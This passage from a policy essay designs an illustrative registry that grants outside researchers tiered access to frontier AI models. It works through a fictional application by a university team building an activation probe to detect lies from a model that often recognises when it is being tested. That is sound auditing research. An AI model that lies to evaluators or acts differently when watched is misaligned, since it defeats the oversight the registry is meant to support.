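Competition law might complicate this, because regulators are suspicious when rivals make arrangements together. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to stop uncertainty about antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments already have the power to permit cooperation on safety. A fund run by a public body would be easier to defend than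 one the companies ran themselves, especially if the companies had no say in which researchers it supported.

Procurement and insurance are more speculative incentives. A government department could favour bidders that admit registered researchers, but a company that does not need the contract could ignore this. An insurer could offer lower premiums to companies that admit researchers if outside research reduced the cost of claims. To set the discount, it would need years of claims data from companies that admitted researchers and from those that did not, and the market for frontier models is probably too young and small to provide it.

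## A model-access registry worked through with one application

An access registry could consist of two linked lists, one of models and one of approved researchers. The design below is an illustration that no government or company has adopted, and the company, model and research team in the example are fictional.

### The two lists

The model list has an entry for each version of a restricted model. The researcher list has an entry for each approved project, linked to one model and one tier. Registry staff can therefore pause every project on a model with a single change, for instance after a tester finds an unexpected dangerous capability.

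| List | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Developer and version | Larkfield, Teal 4.1 |
| Models | Tiers offered | 1 to 3 through an interface, 4 only in a secure room |
| Models | Hazards | Finds software flaws, often recognises tests |
| Models | Use limits | No live targets, no training of general-purpose models on its answers |
| Models | Next review | In 90 days, or when a new version appears |
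| Researchers | Team and institution | Four named people at a state university |
| Researchers | Model and tier | Teal 4.1, Tier 3 |
| Researchers | Project | Testing a lie detector |
| Researchers | Expiry | Project: 90 days. Team's clearance: one year |

Existing proposals cover much of what the model list would record. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted developers to tell the government, in confidence, the size, training methods, training data and known abilities of their largest models. *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, adds the developer's own test results and security standards. Neither proposal involves licensing or would require developers to report which tiers of access they offer to outsiders.

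Two of their rules would need changing. *AI Model Registries* proposes that developers check their entries twice a year. With a median of 49 days between a leading company's frontier releases in 2026, an entry could be three releases out of date before anyone checked it. Hadfield and colleagues would punish a dishonest developer by removing its model from the registry and making the model illegal to use. Without that ban on use, a company that did not want to give researchers access might welcome removal. A fine based on turnover, which *AI Model Registries* suggests, would work better.

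The public could see each model's name, tiers and review date, except that an unreleased model would appear under a code number to avoid revealing the company's launch plans. Only the panel and applicants with confirmed identities could see the details of a model's hazards.

### Why a listing would not certify a model

A place on the list would not mean that a model was safe to release. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains why safety is so difficult to judge. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a company test a new drug before selling it, and can refuse approval based on the results. This works because the agency knows what the product is, which company is responsible for it and when a trial takes place. Doctors also know many of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can count the cases.

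AI fits this pattern poorly. It is unclear which altered versions of a model count as new products, and the business that puts a model to use may not be the one that built it. The hardest problem is that nobody can list all the possible harms. Carpenter illustrates this with a model from insurance, in which incidents happen at random and each has its own cost. In the simplest version:

expected harm = expected number of incidents × average cost of an incident

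An insurer can estimate both numbers for hurricanes from past storms, but has no past cases to use for an AI system that takes over a power grid.

Approving access is easier than approving a model, because the product is one version on one company's servers and the server logs record who used it and how. The possible harms are still uncertain, so the panel could borrow what Carpenter calls "speculative pathology", which means writing detailed accounts of harms that have not yet happened. Carpenter warns against responding to a horrific imagined outcome with the strictest possible rule. The panel would need the same restraint, because an inventive reviewer could imagine a disaster for any application.

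Carpenter also suggests that governments could begin with simple registration and use what they learn to decide whether to regulate further. An access registry would help with this, since it would record what outsiders asked to do and what went wrong.

### Who would run it

A government agency could protect secrets and impose fines. Hadfield and colleagues suggested a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have rule-making power under the state's new law from 1 January 2027. The drawback is political control, since a new administration could stop reviews as abruptly as the NIH did in January 2026.

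An industry body would understand the technology and could start without a new law. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that social media companies have agreed to set up an industry-funded body under the EU's code on disinformation. But AI companies that funded such a body would be paying the people who decide which of their critics get access.

In their 2024 report for Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen prefer an independent intermediary that would vet researchers, hand out subsidised queries and authorise deeper access. Because experts are scarce, they would place it within an existing organisation. For the United States they suggest the National Science Foundation, which already allocates computing to academics. They also describe a weaker version, a review board proposed by Liang and colleagues, which would recommend projects but leave the decision to the company. They doubt voluntary arrangements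 would be enough, because Britain's AI institute had been unable to see some models before release despite the companies' promises.

The best arrangement is probably for a government agency to keep the model list, which contains trade secrets and needs legal force, and for an independent panel to keep the researcher list. Companies could object to an applicant but could not choose the panel's members. The National Science Foundation is a federal agency, so a panel based there would need a law protecting it from political instructions. Splitting the lists also risks applications getting stuck between the agency and the panel.

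### What the team files

Four researchers at a state university have built a lie detector for AI models. They ask a model questions, give it a reason to lie in half the cases, and record its activations as it replies. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the lies from the honest answers. The probe works on open-weight models, and the team wants to know whether it also works on Teal 4.1, a more capable model that often recognises when someone is testing it.

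The application contains:

- proof of each person's identity, and the signature of an official who can bind the university;
- a plan to ask 3,000 questions covering four kinds of lie, training the probe on three kinds and testing it on the fourth;
- the team's results on open-weight models;
- a description of how the team will protect its logins and results;
- a declaration of interests, which shows that one member had a paid internship at a rival of Larkfield two years ago;
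- a letter from the university confirming that the team may use the model for this work.

The team will report the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) shows why the panel should ask for the university's letter. Lavinda studied ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. In eight or nine of them, the public terms left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. Lavinda also described a request to one US university for permission to use a 25-seat workspace that an AI company had already awarded. After 18 days, the only response was an automatic ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but asking for the letter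 at the start at least prevents an approval from running out while the university decides.

### Why the panel grants Tier 3 and refuses Tier 4

Staff confirm the identities and signatures. The internship does not disqualify anyone, because it ended two years ago and the team declared it. The decision depends on whether the project needs this model and whether it needs the tier the team requested.

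The team has asked for Tier 3 access to activations, and also for a Tier 4 copy of the weights on campus in case later experiments require it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide evidence on the value of each in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Some probes received only the replies. Others also received the probabilities of words, or activations from one or more layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the size of the probe and the number of queries, from 100 to 3,000.

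Access to the first of these layers was crucial, and further layers added little. More queries and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, larger probes still helped, but access to more layers did not always help.

The panel therefore grants Tier 3 access for 90 days, with activations from the layer nearest the output and three other layers the team chooses. Ordinary queries would not provide the information the probe needs. The panel refuses Tier 4 because the plan does not require changing the model or seeing all of it, and because Larkfield does not let copies leave its premises.

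The study supports this decision but does not prove it right. Goyal and colleagues note that their results are a lower limit on what auditors could achieve with given resources, so a better method might learn more from the extra layers. A frontier model may also represent its lies differently from the smaller models they tested. The panel therefore explains in its letter that, if the four layers prove inadequate, the team can ask for others or apply to run a specific experiment in Larkfield's secure room.

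### Hosting and publication

The team works through a remote interface on Larkfield's servers. The researchers prepare their program on a mock model, and the interface returns only the probe's scores.

A limit on outgoing data would add protection and barely hinder the team, because the scores for 3,000 replies take up only a few dozen kilobytes. If Teal had 70 billion weights of two bytes each, a full copy would be 140 gigabytes. At a limit of one megabyte a day, smuggling it out would take about 380 years. The limit would not protect smaller secrets, such as the number of layers, so staff would still need to check what the program sends back.

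Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might give researchers a slightly different model from the one other people use. To check, the team sends the same 200 questions through both the research interface and the one Larkfield's approved customers use. A large difference in the answers would need an explanation, though a small one might come from the randomness in how models reply.

The team may publish its method, its scores, the kinds of lie the probe missed and the conditions of its access, but not details of Teal's design. Larkfield sees the paper 20 working days before publication and can ask for redactions only to protect that design or to gain time to repair a dangerous flaw. A low score is not a reason to redact, even if it suggests that nobody can tell when Teal is lying. The panel settles any dispute.

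These terms are much more generous than those of the outside investigation into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

### An appeal and a suspension

The team appeals against the refusal of Tier 4. Three people who took no part in the first decision have ten working days to consider the appeal, and the Tier 3 work goes ahead in the meantime. The team argues that it may need to alter activations to show that they cause the lies rather than merely accompany them. That is a sound scientific reason, but altering activations was not in the original plan, and secure-room access would be enough for it. The appeal fails, and the team gets a written invitation to apply for time in the secure room.

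Larkfield can appeal too, but only on grounds of security or confidentiality, and it has to propose an alternative, as online platforms do under European law.

In the sixth week, one team member's account sends 40,000 queries in a night. Larkfield rightly suspends it at once, since a thief using the account could do a lot of damage before a committee met. It then has one working day to send the logs to the panel, which can compare them with the filed plan. That plan includes only 3,000 questions. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a similar proposal, in which researchers register their plans in advance so that a company can check a flagged account against them.

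The registry marks the project "on hold", the label the NIH used for three of its cell lines in 2013. The NIH's notice gave no end date for that hold, but this panel has five working days to restore, narrow or end the access. The panel finds that a faulty program had been repeating the same questions, and it restores the account with a daily limit. If it had found in the logs that someone was using the account for an attack, it would have ended the project and reviewed the whole team's clearance.

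After 90 days the project renews automatically for another 90 if the team has filed a short report and nobody objects. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no company programme that offers long-term access with automatic renewal, which makes it hard for researchers to plan a study that follows a model over time.

### How much of a model's life a review uses up

A correct decision is of little use if it arrives after the model has become obsolete. The loss is easy to calculate:

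share of frontier life left = 1 − review time ÷ time at the frontier

Suppose a model stays at the frontier for 180 days and the team applies on the first day. A 120-day review leaves 60 days, or a third of the model's useful life. A 20-day review leaves 160 days, or eight ninths. If the project takes 90 days, it ends on day 110 after the shorter review, while the results can still affect how people use the model. After the longer review it ends on day 210, a month too late to have that effect.

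An NIH review can last more than three years. NIH's *Submitted hESC Lines Pending Review* lists 62 lines that were waiting on 16 February 2013. Ten lines from the University of California, San Francisco, had been waiting for 1,170 days, since 4 December 2009, and seven from the company Advanced Cell Technology had also waited more than three years. The other 45 had waited less than nine months. King's College London had filed 32 lines on 30 October 2012, and *Disease-specific human embryonic stem cell lines from King's College London* (2013) reported in September 2013 that the NIH had approved 16 of the college's lines. If those 16 were among the 32 filed in October, they waited up to about 11 months.

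A list of pending cases makes an agency look slower than it is, because cases decided quickly soon leave the list. Applicants who were slow to send documents may also have caused some of the delay. A long wait also matters less for a cell line than for an AI model.

The table compares these waits with two others. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications for research credits, and that unsuccessful applicants got no reply. The European procedure for platform data allows 80 working days.

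| Process | Days | Share of a 180-day frontier life left |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the illustrative registry | 20 | 89% |
| OpenAI research credits, 2024 | 28 to 42 | 84% to 77% |
| European platform data | About 112 | 38% |
| King's College London's stem-cell lines | Up to about 330 | None |
| San Francisco's stem-cell lines, still pending | 1,170 | None |

Even 180 days may be too optimistic. If a model's useful life ends when its developer releases the next one, the median useful life is 49 days. A 20-day review would leave 29 days, or 59 per cent of that time, and by the end of a 120-day review the developer would have released two more models.

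A 20-day target also depends on having enough reviewers. If 30 applications arrive each month and the panel can decide 25, the backlog grows by five a month. After a year it contains 60 applications, and a new applicant waits more than two months before review begins. The NIH had a backlog from the start. On the day it approved its first 13 lines, it had another 96 to consider, according to its *First Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines Approved for Use* (2009).

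The registry should measure the time from application to first use, as Lavinda recommends. Seven of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study reported nothing about use or results, so a programme could count an award as a success even if the researcher never managed to log in.

### Faster routes and what could go wrong with them

The panel could save the most time by approving people and institutions before they have a project. It would then have to check only the plan, which might take five days. If a model stays at the frontier for 180 days, that would leave 97 per cent of the period. Without this clearance, work before a model's release would hardly be possible, since outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues.

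Advance approval goes out of date, though, and the registry would not show a researcher's new job unless the researcher reported it. Advance approval could also keep newcomers from building up a record, because a company in a hurry would turn to people who already had clearance. The panel could reserve some projects for first-time applicants, but they would need more help and make more mistakes.

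Approving a whole family of models at once would save researchers from applying again for each release. *AI Model Registries* proposes this grouping to reduce developers' paperwork. Family-wide approval would particularly suit the lie-detection team, because a probe that works on Teal 4.1 may fail on Teal 4.2, and it would be useful to find that out.

However, two models with similar names can have very different abilities. If Teal 4.2 turned out to be far better at designing pathogens, an approval that carried over would cover a danger nobody had reviewed. Companies also choose the names, so Larkfield could call a minor update "Teal 5" to shut out an annoying critic, or keep the old name on a major change to avoid a review. Approval should therefore carry over unless tests show that the new version crosses a stated danger level, in which case the panel would have ten days to decide whether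 to renew the approval.

Provisional access would let a team begin while the review continued. In a cautious version, the lie-detection team would start with the mock model, which would save perhaps two weeks and put no secrets at risk. Provisional Tier 3 access would save more time, but if the panel then rejected the team, the researchers would still know what they had learned about Teal.

Temporary permission also tends to last. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments for required further research. The drugs were already on sale, so the companies had less reason to hurry. A provisional approval should therefore end on a fixed date unless the panel confirms it. That gives the team a reason to send in missing documents promptly, but a slow panel could shut down an honest project halfway through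 by failing to meet.
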